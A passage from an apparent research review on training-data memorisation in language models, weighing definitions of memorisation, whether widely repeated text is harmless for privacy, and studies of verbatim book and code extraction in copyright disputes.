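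Later work gives the distinction some support. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, used the same cut-off to study how Pythia's parameters change during training. Training on other text had little effect on recollected sequences but tended to undo the memorisation of recited ones, which suggests that the model needs repeated copies to keep them. The study used only 32 sequences of each kind, simulated the training steps, and did not test whether the behaviour changes at five copies or at some other number.

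Eichin and colleagues also failed to reproduce 10 to 20 per cent of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorised by the same models. They attribute this mostly to tiny numerical differences between computer systems. A sequence failed the exact test if even a few tokens differed, so one that counts as memorised in one laboratory may not in another.

### Contextual memorisation

A string can be predictable even if the model has never encountered it. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, compare an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have guessed many of the words anyway and so relies less on memory. Contextual memorisation subtracts what a model could have guessed:

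mem(s) = (L_out − L_in) / L_out

L_in is the model's loss on string s after training on data that include it. L_out is the lowest loss on s that a model reaches at any point while training on the same kind of data without s. The string counts as memorised only if L_in is below L_out.

The losses in this table are invented, except that ten equally likely digits give a loss of about 2.3 per digit.

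| String | L_out | L_in | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The numbers from 1 to 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Lind's phone number | 2.3 | 0.2 | 0.91 |
| Software licence | 1.5 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

The licence has the highest score, but each copy of it scores about zero under counterfactual memorisation. The scores differ because Ghosh and colleagues remove every copy of a string from the comparison data, while Zhang and colleagues' comparison models were usually still trained on some copies of a repeated text. If near-copies of the licence remained in Ghosh and colleagues' comparison data, L_out would be much lower and the score could fall to almost zero.

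Taking the lowest loss across all of training also makes the test stricter. Suppose that after five passes a model trained with a string has a loss of 1.2 on it, and one trained without it has a loss of 1.4. A comparison at that moment indicates memorisation. But if the second model later reaches 1.0 by learning the language better, general learning is enough to reach the first model's 1.2, so the stricter test does not yet count the string as memorised.

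Ghosh and colleagues ran their main experiments on strings generated from the fixed grammar rules of artificial languages. They first counted a string as memorised when its loss fell below 0.2. By that measure, the most frequent of three strings was memorised after 6 passes and the least frequent after 12. Under the contextual measure, the least frequent string was memorised first and the most frequent last. Across a whole dataset, the most frequent and least frequent tenths of strings were about equally memorised.

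This result may not carry over to private data. In an artificial language, a frequent string shares many grammar rules with other strings, so a model can predict it without having seen it. A phone number may appear on 1,000 pages, but its digits follow no rule, so removing every copy would leave a model no basis for predicting them. Contextual memorisation discounts predictability, which often accompanies repetition in ordinary text but is a separate property.

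### Comparing training text with matched new text

A large finished model usually can't be retrained without a particular string, so Cooper and colleagues estimate predictability from text the model could not have been trained on, such as articles written after its training data ended. They call this a matched comparison because the new text must resemble the training text in source, format and length.

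The procedure gives both sets the same kind of prompt and scores each passage by the probability that the model produces its true ending. For a training passage s and N new passages, the researchers calculate

p(s) = (1 + number of new passages that score at least as high as s) / (N + 1)

They claim memorisation only if p(s) is at most a false-positive rate chosen in advance. With 999 new passages and a rate of 1 per cent, s must score above the tenth-highest new passage. If s were new text of the same kind, it would be equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it would reach the top ten only 1 per cent of the time.

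Exposure similarly compares a planted number with other random numbers. An exposure of 10 means that only about one candidate in 1,000 scores as well. The matched comparison extends this idea to ordinary text, where nobody can list all the alternatives. It also accounts for "repeat after me" prompts, which raise the scores of old and new text equally.

Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 from entries dated after the training data cutoff. They prompted the model with 50 tokens from each passage and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 10 or 50 tokens.

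| Length of ending | Training passages completed | False-positive rate from new passages | Second rate as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | about 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | about 5% |

About a quarter of the short matches could therefore come from ordinary prediction, although the comparison doesn't show which ones. The 0.04 per cent for long endings comes from a single new passage, plus a small upward adjustment built into the method. That passage turned out to contain text from the training data, so the true rate is probably lower.

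A model's probability for an ending gives more information than a yes-or-no match. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1 per cent, and after subtracting that rate, the researchers counted 2.64 per cent of the 50-token endings as memorised, compared with 1.06 per cent of the 10-token endings. The model generated the longer endings less often, but they gave more evidence of memorisation because new text of that length almost never received a comparable probability. One calibrated threshold for the 50-token endings was a probability of 0.0000089.

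At that probability, a user would need about 340,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the ending. Cooper and colleagues therefore reserve "extractable memorisation" for strings that pass the comparison and that the model produces within a realistic number of attempts. A string that fails the comparison may still be memorised, since the model might produce it in response to another prompt.

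The method depends on finding suitable new text. There are no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, for example, so a researcher would have to use other detective fiction, which is a looser match. New text can also quote old text, which may set the threshold too high. The variant used for whole books compares each book with a later one by the same author.

A matched comparison separates memorised text from predictable text, regardless of the number of copies. A new sentence that a model completes through general knowledge could satisfy the formula for 1-eidetic memorisation, but it would not count as memorised under this comparison. The licence and the phone number would both count.

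### One phone number and one licence under each definition

The table assumes that the phone number occurs once on its page, that its digits are random, and that greedy decoding produces both strings when the model receives the text before them. For differential privacy, it assumes that the model was trained with ε = 2 and that each page counts as one record.

| Definition | Phone number on 1 page | Licence on 10,000 pages |
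|---|---|---|
| k-eidetic memorisation | Memorised at k = 1 | Memorised only at k = 10,000 or more |
| Exposure | At or near the maximum | Undefined, for lack of random alternatives |
| Counterfactual memorisation | High | About zero for each copy |
| Differential privacy | Page can make output at most about 7.4 times as likely | No meaningful limit |
| Discoverable extraction | Extractable | Extractable |
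| Probabilistic extraction | Extractable, perhaps after more attempts | Extractable |
| Sorting by number of copies and pattern | Recollection | Recitation |
| Contextual memorisation | High | High, if no near-copies remain in the comparison data |
| Matched comparison | Memorised, judged against random numbers | Memorised, judged against unfamiliar licences |

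## The argument that widely repeated text does little privacy harm

Several of these definitions treat the licence and the phone number differently, but none of them explains why people should mind the reproduction of one more than the other. For privacy, the usual explanation is an argument in four steps:

1. Text that appears in many training examples is already available to many people.
2. Repeating what is already widely available reveals little.
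3. Users want models to know some of this text, such as scripture, famous speeches and common facts.
4. Extracting widely repeated text is therefore only a weak privacy concern.

Neel and Chang make the firmest claim about the link between copies and privacy, writing that private information "will have low k". Carlini and colleagues write only that a smaller k makes harm more likely, but they use k as their formal measure of how private an extracted string is when describing an attacker's aims.

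Carlini and colleagues also partly rely on the idea that repeating public text reveals little. They chose GPT-2 as their target because the model was public and its data came from the open web, so anything they extracted was already public. But they masked personal details in their paper and asked Peter W. for permission before using his case, so they evidently thought repeating public details could still do some harm.

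Few people dispute that users want models to know some repeated text. Neel and Chang point out that a model asked for the capital of Rhode Island should answer "Providence". Wallace and colleagues call memorising the digits of pi fairly benign. They would want a developer to keep a US president's biography in the training data even after removing Peter W.'s details.

Ghosh and colleagues come closest to defending the conclusion. They inspected strings that an earlier study listed as memorised by a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. The strings were either predictable patterns, such as lists of consecutive dates, or text common on the internet, such as licences, Bible passages and code. They report that neither group contained sensitive personal information, and conclude that tests based on reproduction overstate privacy risks. As further evidence, they gave 10,000 of the strings to OLMo-1B,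 a model trained on a different dataset. It reproduced 52 per cent of them with at least 90 per cent accuracy, which they take to mean that those strings are predictable from context.

Two of the paper's examples weaken this conclusion. One is a licence notice that includes a software developer's name and email address. The developer probably included these on purpose, so reproducing them may do little harm, but they are still personal information. The other contains a cryptographic hash, a random-looking code that lets a browser check whether a file has been altered. Both models completed the hash perfectly. They could not have guessed it from context, so both datasets probably contained copies of it. A private phone number copied across many websites could pass the same test and look just as predictable.

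### Copies are not readers

The number of documents that contain a string is different from the number of people who could read it. The two are at least related for pages on the open web, which anyone can visit, but they may be unrelated for a company's internal email.

Brown and colleagues give the example of a company credit card number that employees repeatedly send to one another. If a developer trained a model on the company's email, the number might have a document count of several hundred, although nobody outside the company knew it.

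Their other main example is the Panama Papers, a leak of legal and financial documents about shell companies that some of their owners used to evade tax. More than 300 journalists discussed the documents for over a year before publishing their findings in 2016. A model trained on the journalists' emails could have revealed the investigation, or the names of suspects and sources. Deduplication would not necessarily have prevented this, because the emails discussed the same secret in different words.

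The Panama Papers also show that information can stop being secret without any change in how often it appears in a dataset. Once the journalists published, most of their findings were no longer confidential, but their sources' identities still needed protection. Publication would not have changed how many times an archive of their emails mentioned the findings or the sources.

Brown and colleagues conclude from such cases that "there is no one number k" above which people can assume that shared information is not sensitive. People may tell their closest secrets to a few friends in a group chat or discuss the same matters in a large support forum, and governments share sensitive information with thousands of employees. Here k is the number of people who share the information, whereas in eidetic memorisation it is the number of training examples that contain it. The objection applies even more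 strongly to training examples, because a small group can write very many messages.

Carlini and colleagues concede a similar case. A company may constantly discuss an upcoming product in private, so the product's name has a high k in the company's messages but is still sensitive. The name is a business secret rather than personal information, but here too a high k does not mean the text is safe to reveal.

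All these examples are hypothetical, since nobody is known to have trained a model on those messages. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) provides real data from Enron, an energy company whose internal email became public after it collapsed in 2001. The emails are part of the Pile, and the researchers checked which email addresses in them language models would produce. Of 1,806 addresses that occurred once, the models produced 3, or about one in 600. Of 4,422 addresses that occurred at least 50 times, they produced 1,191, or about one in four. Addresses that occurred 14 times or more were a fifth of the total but 83 per cent of those recovered. Phone numbers followed the same pattern.

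An address can become this common through email signatures and quoted replies, without anyone publishing it. Most of the personal data extracted from these models was therefore repeated data, the kind the argument treats as safe. The harm here is probably small, since many of the addresses belonged to a company that no longer exists. But a developer who trained a model on a working company's email would have the same problem with current details. The researchers tested only Enron data because they know of no other public collection rich in real personal details and part of a known training set.

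Even a public web page may have almost no readers. Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, cite a security company's scan of Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. The archive from December 2024 contained about 12,000 passwords and access keys that still worked, and 63 per cent of them appeared on more than one page. The pages' owners surely did not mean to publish the keys, and few visitors would have noticed them. Mireshghallah and Li do not show that a model has reproduced any of these keys. If one did, it could still harm the key's owner, even if the key had appeared on several pages.

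These cases refute the claim that private information always has a low k, but not the weaker claim that a low k makes harm more likely. Testing the weaker claim would require comparing the proportions of rare and common strings that are private, and Brown and colleagues give examples instead of counts.

### Public in one setting, private in another

If a string is already available to many people, whether repeating it harms privacy depends on what privacy protects. If privacy means secrecy, there is nothing left to protect. Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, proposed a different view called contextual integrity. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argues that each setting has norms about which information people may gather there and how they may pass it on, and that breaking those norms violates privacy even if the information was never secret. She was writing mainly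 about surveillance in public places.

Zimmer (2005), in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)*, explains the two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness determine what people may reveal in a given setting. For example, a patient may appropriately tell a doctor about a physical condition, but the doctor should not ask about the patient's salary. Norms of distribution determine where the information may go next. The doctor may discuss the condition with a specialist but not with the patient's employer. As *What's Privacy Good for?* (2025) puts it, the theory avoids having to define any data as inherently private or public.

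Brown and colleagues list five features that determine whether sharing information is acceptable, and changing any one of them can change the answer. One feature, the transmission principle, is the condition under which someone passes the information on, such as confidentiality between doctor and patient. The table applies the five features to Peter W., whose contact details were on six professional web pages. Wallace and colleagues suggest that a customer service chatbot built on GPT-2 might accidentally give out those details.

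| Feature | Peter W.'s details on the web | The same details from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Data subject | Peter W. | Peter W. |
| Information type | Work contact details | Work contact details |
| Sender | Peter W., through professional pages | A company's chatbot |
| Recipient | People interested in his work | A customer with an unrelated question |
| Transmission principle | For contacting him about a software project | None |

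The information is the same in both columns, but three of the five features differ. The number of copies isn't one of the five, but it can still be evidence, because if many people openly share a fact, the norms probably allow it.

Wallace and colleagues describe a worse case, in which GPT-2 invented a chat about transgender rights and attributed it to two real users. Their usernames appear only twice on the web, both times in private chat logs that someone leaked as part of GamerGate, an online harassment campaign. The logs were public only because of that earlier breach of privacy.

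Both cases show that public information can still be private in the sense that matters to the person concerned. But Peter W.'s details were on six pages and the usernames on two, so a defender of the argument could reply that these strings are rare, not widely repeated.

Doxing, which means publishing someone's private details to expose them, is a better test. Brown and colleagues mention it as a reason text on the web may not be meant for the public. If 2,000 forum posts give a woman's home address, the address has a high document count because many people have tried to hurt her, and the count indicates how far the breach has spread. A model that outputs the address reveals nothing new to someone who has already read one of the posts, but it can reveal the address to people who have never visited the forum, and one of them may go to her house.

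Text can also disappear from the web after a developer has collected it. Carlini and colleagues found that GPT-2 had memorised content that was no longer on its original pages. They knew of it only because Google still had stored copies, and apart from those copies, the model had become the main way to obtain it. Some of it was trivial, such as error messages from a misconfigured server, since repaired. But the same could happen to a news report that a thousand sites copied and later took down because it accused the wrong person. The report would still have a document count of 1,000 in the training data, although hardly anyone could find it elsewhere.

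### Knowing a fact and reciting a text

The point about what users want is true, but it supports less than it seems to, because most of the examples are facts, and a model can state a fact without reciting any particular text. If a hospital letter about a politician's illness had leaked and hundreds of websites had copied it, a model could tell users what the illness was without reproducing the letter, which might also contain the politician's home address and the names of relatives.

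Users sometimes need the exact wording of a text, such as a psalm, the Gettysburg Address or a software licence. Reciting these texts does no harm to anyone's privacy because people wrote or spread them for a wide audience. Users' desire for a text is a benefit to weigh against harm, but it does not reduce the harm when the text is about somebody who objects.

Neel and Chang also treat recitation separately. They contrast the question about Rhode Island with a model reciting the first act of *Hamlet*, their example of the copyright problem, although the play has long been out of copyright. Protected works are a separate problem, because a famous novel can still be under copyright.

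### Harm without a copied record

Mireshghallah and Li reach a conclusion that resembles the fourth step of the argument, but for different reasons. They call the verbatim repetition of pre-training data, the large general collection on which developers first train a model, "overrated" as a privacy threat. They argue that models seldom reproduce text that appeared fewer than four times in training, because developers use enormous datasets and go over them only a few times. The four-step argument instead holds that common text is harmless.

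Neither argument covers a private string that has enough copies for a model to reproduce it but is still unknown to most people, like the card number in the company's email. If both arguments were right, almost no memorisation would threaten privacy, because nobody could extract rare text and everybody would already have common text.

The claim about rare text is also weaker than Mireshghallah and Li suggest. They cite the GPT-2 study for it, but Carlini and colleagues did not test a cut-off of four and concluded that extraction also works in practice on text with only a few copies. Mireshghallah and Li do accept that memorisation is a real risk in fine-tuning, where developers make more passes over smaller datasets.

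Their main complaint is that researchers concentrate too much on models leaking their training data, the subject of 48 per cent of the 1,322 papers on AI and privacy they examined from leading conferences between 2016 and 2025. They think researchers should pay more attention to other risks, such as tools that search for scattered facts about a person and put them together. In one test, ChatGPT's research tool searched the web and found the name of someone's pet cat in a comment hidden in a page's code, which required no memorisation. Websites often ask for a pet's name when a user has forgotten a password, so a stranger could use the name to take over an account.

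KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disclosure*, develop a similar idea, which they call compositional privacy harm. A chain of events causes such harm if it meets three conditions:

- Each step is lawful on its own.
- The harm would not have happened without every step.
- The chain as a whole carries information out of the setting in which the person shared it, breaks the norms of that setting and has a real effect on the person.

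In their example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to tell insurers about a past diagnosis. She talks to a chatbot about her fear that the cancer will return, and the chatbot's memory feature stores what she said. Later she asks it to help with an insurance form. It drafts answers that never mention cancer but refer to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software rates her as a higher risk. Nobody has copied a record, and no step would look wrong if examined on its own.

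This example involves a memory feature that stores notes from a user's conversations, not text that a model memorised in training, so it is not direct evidence about widely repeated text. KC and colleagues also make a legal argument, based on European Union law, and do not measure how often such chains occur. Their example does cast doubt on the assumption that harm depends on how much a single output reveals.

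Repeated text can contribute to the same kind of harm. A man's employer, his running club and his daughter's school might each appear on dozens of web pages. A stranger who got all three from a model would know where to find him on most days of the week, even if no training document contained all three. In one sample, GPT-2 repeated the real Instagram biography of a pornography producer, then wrongly described an American fashion model as a pornography actress. Counting the documents that contain either name would not reveal this risk.

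*What's Privacy Good for?* offers some evidence that people see harm in the use of ordinary information. The researchers asked participants in an online study about AI systems that use personal data to make decisions in education or employment. Participants expected the use of demographic data or personality traits to lead to stereotyping, discrimination or manipulation, but they were much less inclined to regard such data as inherently private. These harms were expected, not observed, but the answers suggest that people do not judge the use of information only by how secret it is.

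### Repairing the argument

A defender could count independent public sources instead of training examples. The company card number would then have a count of zero, however many emails contained it, and a leaked customer list on forty websites would have a count of one. Scripture would keep a high count because many publishers print it independently. This would correct most of the errors described so far.

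It would not fix the doxing case, in which many people may post the same address independently. It would also be hard to carry out, because a developer would have to determine which websites copied from which, and whether the original publisher had any right to release the information. Training data seldom contains the answers. The developer would then be judging who published a text and for what purpose, which is close to what contextual integrity requires.

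Another reply is that k was only ever a guide to where to look. *TRAP* (2026), a study of how models memorise private details, supports using it this way. It argues that the details that matter most are rare values a model cannot predict, such as a phone number in an otherwise ordinary essay. The average loss on held-out text does not reveal such details, so *TRAP* recommends testing them directly and comparing them with similar details the model has never seen.

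A guide of this kind can be accurate and still miss most of the harm. In an invented example, a researcher extracts 1,000 rare strings, of which 5 per cent are private, and 100,000 common ones, of which 0.1 per cent are private. It makes sense to check the rare strings first because each is 50 times as likely to be private, but they include only 50 private strings, compared with 100 among the common ones. The Enron results are similar, because a search limited to addresses with fewer than 14 occurrences would have missed 83 per cent of those that the models produced.

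A defender could also separate public figures from private people. Wallace and colleagues make this distinction when they contrast Peter W. with a US president, and Carlini and colleagues left people in the news out of their count of named individuals. The distinction is sensible and explains why a model may recite a president's date of birth but not a stranger's.

However, it would be better to draw the line by whether a particular piece of information belongs to someone's public role than by the person's status alone. GPT-2 had memorised links from the stolen emails of John Podesta, a US political adviser, which WikiLeaks had published. Podesta was a public figure, but the emails were private correspondence. A private person can also become widely known as the victim of a crime, but even a thousand news reports about a murder don't make the family's phone number public. Brown and colleagues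 make a similar point about phone numbers, which are sensitive when they belong to a private individual but benign when they belong to a company.

With these corrections, the argument holds for text that people deliberately published for a general audience, such as scripture, licences, speeches and encyclopedia facts. Such text makes up a lot of what models repeat. But it is harmless because of its purpose and audience, which are also often the reason it has been copied so many times.

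Brown and colleagues would not use the count at all. They recommend training language models only on text that its writers explicitly intended for public use, and adapting a model to private text only if the text's owner is the model's sole user. They admit that text intended for public use is hard to separate from the rest of the web. Their standard would also exclude much harmless material whose writers never said who it was for.

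### Obscure strings that harm nobody

Rare text can be harmless, just as common text can be harmful, but researchers sometimes assume that rare text is sensitive. Brown and colleagues, who reject the idea that common text is safe, describe unusual training examples in passing as "atypical (thus sensitive)".

The clearest cases of 1-eidetic memorisation in GPT-2 suggest that extracting a rare string is not necessarily harmful. These cases are random-looking strings, and their randomness makes them good evidence of memorisation but has no bearing on harm. Other random-looking strings included product model numbers and the codes that programmers' tools assign to each saved version of a file. One was an encoded reference to an image file, although Carlini and colleagues could not find out where it came from. Their tally of memorised samples, which is not limited to rare text, has 144 entries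 for log files, configuration files and random strings, compared with 78 for named individuals and contact details.

Text can also be rare in a dataset because of its language. For example, a Japanese proverb known to millions of people would be rare in a mostly English dataset. *How much do language models memorize?* trained a 20-million-parameter model on about 65,000 sequences of mostly English text and scored each sequence by how many of its words were rare in the rest of the data. Sequences with more rare words were more strongly memorised, and the most memorised typically contained words from other languages.

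It is often impossible to tell from a string alone whether it is harmless. A random code might label a software record, or it might be a working password. Some of the codes that GPT-2 memorised were identifiers for tracking advertisements, which could matter if they led back to a particular person. GPT-2 also reproduced Reddit links from a single document. Each link leads to a public discussion and by itself reveals nothing about anyone, but someone compiled the document to label Reddit users who often posted on certain topics. A model that reproduced the labels along with the links would disclose a list of people and their interests.

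The table sorts the main cases by how common the text is and how reproducing it would affect privacy or confidentiality. The entries for the card number, the investigation and the product name apply if a developer has trained a model on the internal messages.

| Case | Rare or common in the training data | Harmful or harmless | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software licence | Common | Harmless | Its users want others to copy it |
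| Bible verse | Common | Harmless | Written and printed for everyone |
| Capital of Rhode Island | Common | Harmless | A public fact about no one in particular |
| Company credit card number | Common | Harmful | Outsiders could spend the money |
| Panama Papers investigation before publication | Common | Harmful | Could expose sources and suspects |
| Name of an unreleased product | Common | Harmful | A business secret, however often staff mention it |
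| Working password on several web pages | Common | Harmful | It still opens an account |
| Home address spread by harassers | Common | Harmful | Each new reader adds to the danger |
| Peter W.'s contact details | Rare | Harmful in the wrong setting | He shared them for one purpose |
| Usernames from leaked chat logs | Rare | Harmful | They became public through a breach |
| Random label for a software record | Rare | Harmless | It identifies no person and opens nothing |
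| Link to a public Reddit discussion | Rare | Harmless by itself | Anyone may read the discussion |

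## Famous books and the conflict with copyright

The four-step argument works well for privacy when the repeated text is a famous novel. J. K. Rowling wrote *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* for the public, and shops and libraries stock it around the world, so a model that recites a chapter reveals nobody's secret. But copyright gives an author control over copying for a limited period, however many copies exist. The copies also make the novel easier to extract, so some of the most serious copyright cases involve texts that are safest under the privacy argument.

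Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, explain how privacy violations differ from copyright infringement. A model that reveals a patient's diagnosis violates the patient's privacy whatever words it uses, even though the diagnosis may amount to only a few bits of information. Copyright protects an author's particular wording, not the ideas, and a few bits are too little to infringe it. A page of a novel can be copyrighted even if it contains nothing private.

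The third step of the argument, that users want models to know the text, can even count against the developer. People who want to read a novel are its market, so a model that supplies the text could reduce the author's sales.

### The same count with different rights

Suppose a training set contains the full text of a Sherlock Holmes story on 500 web pages and that of a recent bestseller on 500 others. The smallest valid k is 500 for both, deduplication affects them in the same way, and neither contains anything private. But the Holmes story's copyright has expired, so anyone may reprint it, while copying the bestseller requires permission or a legal exception.

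A book's copyright status can differ between countries. The copyright on George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, published in 1949, expired in Britain at the end of 2020 but runs until the end of 2044 in the United States. When a model recites the novel, the string and its document count are the same in both countries, but of the two, only the United States still protects the text.

A high number of copies is some evidence, though weak, that a text is free to copy, because anyone is allowed to post an old classic and many people do. Popular recent novels are the main exception, because fans quote them and pirates upload them.

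### From one page to a whole novel

The first well-known example came from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020 and which was about 100 times larger than GPT-2. Wallace and colleagues gave it the beginning of the third chapter of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, and it reproduced about 240 words, roughly a page, before its first mistake. OpenAI had told the US patent office that well-constructed systems generally do not reproduce substantial parts of works in their training data. The page was a counterexample, but it could not show how much of the book the model had memorised or how many other books it could recite.

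In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) measured this for 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated e-books that several developers have used for training. The researchers chose 100 at random. For the other 100, they picked popular books, obscure ones and books by authors who were suing Meta, the developer of the Llama models.

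The researchers gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would produce exactly the next 50 when sampling from its 40 most likely tokens at each step. They then moved ten characters forward and repeated the test, continuing to the end of the book. *The Great Gatsby* yields about 27,000 overlapping passages. A passage counted as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1 per cent, or about one success in 1,000 attempts. The researchers define a book's coverage as the share of its characters that fall within the last 50 tokens of at least one extracted passage.

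To check that the method was detecting memorisation rather than good guessing, they ran it on four books published in 2025, after the Llama models were trained. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing came close to the threshold. They also tested Phi 4, whose developers had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. The only passages it reproduced from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were widely copied quotations, such as verses from the King James Bible and a line from a speech by Barack Obama.

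The table shows how coverage varies by model, book and required probability. *Sandman Slim* is a fantasy novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta.

| Model | Book | At least 1% | At least 10% | At least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Harry Potter*, first book | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama 1 65B | *Harry Potter*, first book | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
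| Llama 1 65B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Harry Potter*, first book | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Pythia 12B | *Sandman Slim* | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

At the 0.1 per cent threshold, Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of the *Harry Potter* book reaches about 96 per cent. All three models were trained on both novels, so that alone does not explain the difference. Most models memorised almost nothing of most of the 200 books. For random passages from all of Books3, Llama 3.1 70B's extraction rate was about 0.6 per cent. That average is of little use to a particular author, because copyright cases concern particular works.

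Repetition probably explains much of the spread between books. Cooper and colleagues found that the seven largest models had all memorised the same two regions of Toni Morrison's *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations, which the researchers confirmed are widespread on the internet. The Books3 edition of *Harry Potter* has British spelling, but Llama 3.1 70B wrote "Mom" where that edition has "Mum", so it had probably been trained on at least one American copy as well. However, the researchers did not count copies in Llama's training data, and copies cannot be the whole explanation. Developers' training choices also matter, since Llama 3.1 70B's coverage of Paulo Coelho's *The Alchemist* was about 49 per cent, compared with 6 per cent for Qwen 2.5 72B, a Chinese model of similar size.

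High coverage does not mean that a user can extract a whole book at once. The test supplies 50 tokens of the book's text for every 50 it requests, so copying a novel this way would require already having half of it. The researchers therefore tried a different procedure on *Harry Potter*, giving Llama 3.1 70B only the opening "Mr. and Mrs. D". They used beam search to generate 50 tokens at a time and fed the model's output back to it. When the output stopped at the end of a chapter, they inserted the next chapter heading. The model produced nearly the whole 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. Most of the differences were in formatting and spelling.

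This was an extreme case. A similar procedure with *Sandman Slim* produced a new story in the style of the original. Extraction is not limited to models that users can download. Lemley and Cooper (2026) report in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* that Ahmed and colleagues obtained large amounts of nearly verbatim book text from commercial systems in 2026.

### Text that is memorised but out of reach

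In their July 2026 paper on matched comparison, Cooper and colleagues separated what Llama 3.1 70B has memorised from what a user could realistically obtain. They took four books from the model's training data and counted a passage as memorised if the model gave it a higher probability than any passage in a later book by the same author.

The researchers first had to remove old quotations from the later books. *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the comparison for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's poem "The Raven", which the model had learned from other sources. Without such passages, the thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, far below the 0.1 per cent that the 2025 study required.

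By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5 per cent of Dan Brown's *The Da Vinci Code*, 53.3 per cent of *The Hunger Games* and 31.3 per cent of *We Were Eight Years in Power*. In the fourth book, *Killer Instinct*, only one passage exceeded the threshold.

Much of this text would never appear in practice. A user would need about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a passage whose probability is 10⁻²¹. At 1,000 attempts a second, that would take nearly seven times the age of the universe. The researchers chose 100,000 attempts per passage as a realistic limit. Within that limit, a user could obtain 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. Allowing up to five token edits in each 50-token ending raises the share to at least 18.7 per cent.

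To reach even the lower figure, a user would have to enter the right 50 tokens each time and recognise the correct ending among up to 100,000 outputs, which is much harder than buying the book. But the limit applies to random sampling, and other decoding methods can sometimes find an unlikely passage much faster, so a determined person might be able to extract more than 12.3 per cent.

### The defence from ubiquity

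Companies whose models repeat protected text have sometimes pointed out that the text was already widespread. GitHub (2021) gave the most detailed evidence for this in a study of Copilot, its tool for suggesting code. The study covered 453,780 Python suggestions made to nearly 300 employees who had used an early version in their daily work. GitHub used an automatic filter to find suggestions that shared a run of at least 60 words or symbols with the training data, counting any matching code the user had already typed.

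The filter found 473 suggestions, of which 185 remained after near-repeats were removed. A manual check then excluded 144 that were repetitive patterns, standard lists such as the Greek alphabet, or the usual way of doing a simple task. That left 41 real quotations, about one for every ten weeks that an employee used the tool. All 41 appeared in at least 10 files in the training data, and 35 appeared in more than 100. One was the GNU General Public License, a software licence that occurred more than 700,000 times. The study concluded that Copilot "mostly quotes code that everybody quotes".

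Some lawyers and commentators found this reassuring. The most important aspect of the study, according to TechnoLlama's *Is GitHub's Copilot potentially infringing copyright?*, was that the copied code tended to be very common, mostly text from the start of a file. This view has a sound legal basis, since copyright covers only original expression. If thousands of programmers write the same ten lines because the task allows few alternatives, those lines may have no protection.

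But code can also be common because thousands of people copied one person's original work. The study's count does not separate copied code from code that programmers would write independently, and its manual check had already removed much of the second kind. One of the quotations came almost directly from coursework for a robotics class that people had uploaded in several variations. The number of uploads does not show whether its writer allowed others to use it. The argument from common code fails for novels, because no two novelists independently write the same page.

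*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, citing examples of ChatGPT reproducing its articles. OpenAI (2024) replied on 8 January that memorisation is a "rare failure" that is more common when content appears on many public websites. It said the examples seemed to come from old articles that had "proliferated" on other sites. It also accused the newspaper of manipulating prompts, often by including long excerpts of articles.

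This explanation of why the model produced these articles fits the evidence on repetition. OpenAI did not say that the other copies made the reproduction lawful, and its explanation does not support that conclusion. A website that reposts an article without permission cannot give OpenAI permission to copy it. Silicon Republic's *NYT AI lawsuit is ‘without merit’, says OpenAI* quotes a reply from the newspaper's lead lawyer, Ian Crosby, who said the company had conceded using the newspaper's work to build ChatGPT. He argued that the defendants were taking advantage of the newspaper's investment to build products that could replace it.

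The complaint about prompts is stronger than the point about copies, because if a user must paste in half an article to get the other half, the output is a poor substitute for a subscription. But such long prompts aren't always necessary. With *Harry Potter*, a few words were enough to start a model reproducing the whole book.

GitHub's later practice takes little account of how common the code is. The 2021 study had already proposed that Copilot tell users when it quotes code and where that code comes from. GitHub (2023) introduced a feature that displays the matching code, the projects that contain it and the licence of each project. According to GitHub's documentation, Copilot now either discards suggestions that match public code or shows them with a reference. A programmer who has to follow a licence needs that reference even when the code appears in many projects.

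### Near access-freeness

In American law, an author who alleges copying must prove that the defendant had access to the work and that the two texts are substantially similar. Two poets who independently write the same poem therefore do not infringe each other's rights. Vyas and colleagues turned these requirements into a mathematical condition called near access-freeness, which compares a model with one that had no access to the work.

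For each copyrighted work C, the developer chooses a reference model, safe_C, trained without access to C. In the strict version of the definition, a model p is near access-free within b bits if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

p(y | x) ≤ 2^b × safe_C(y | x)

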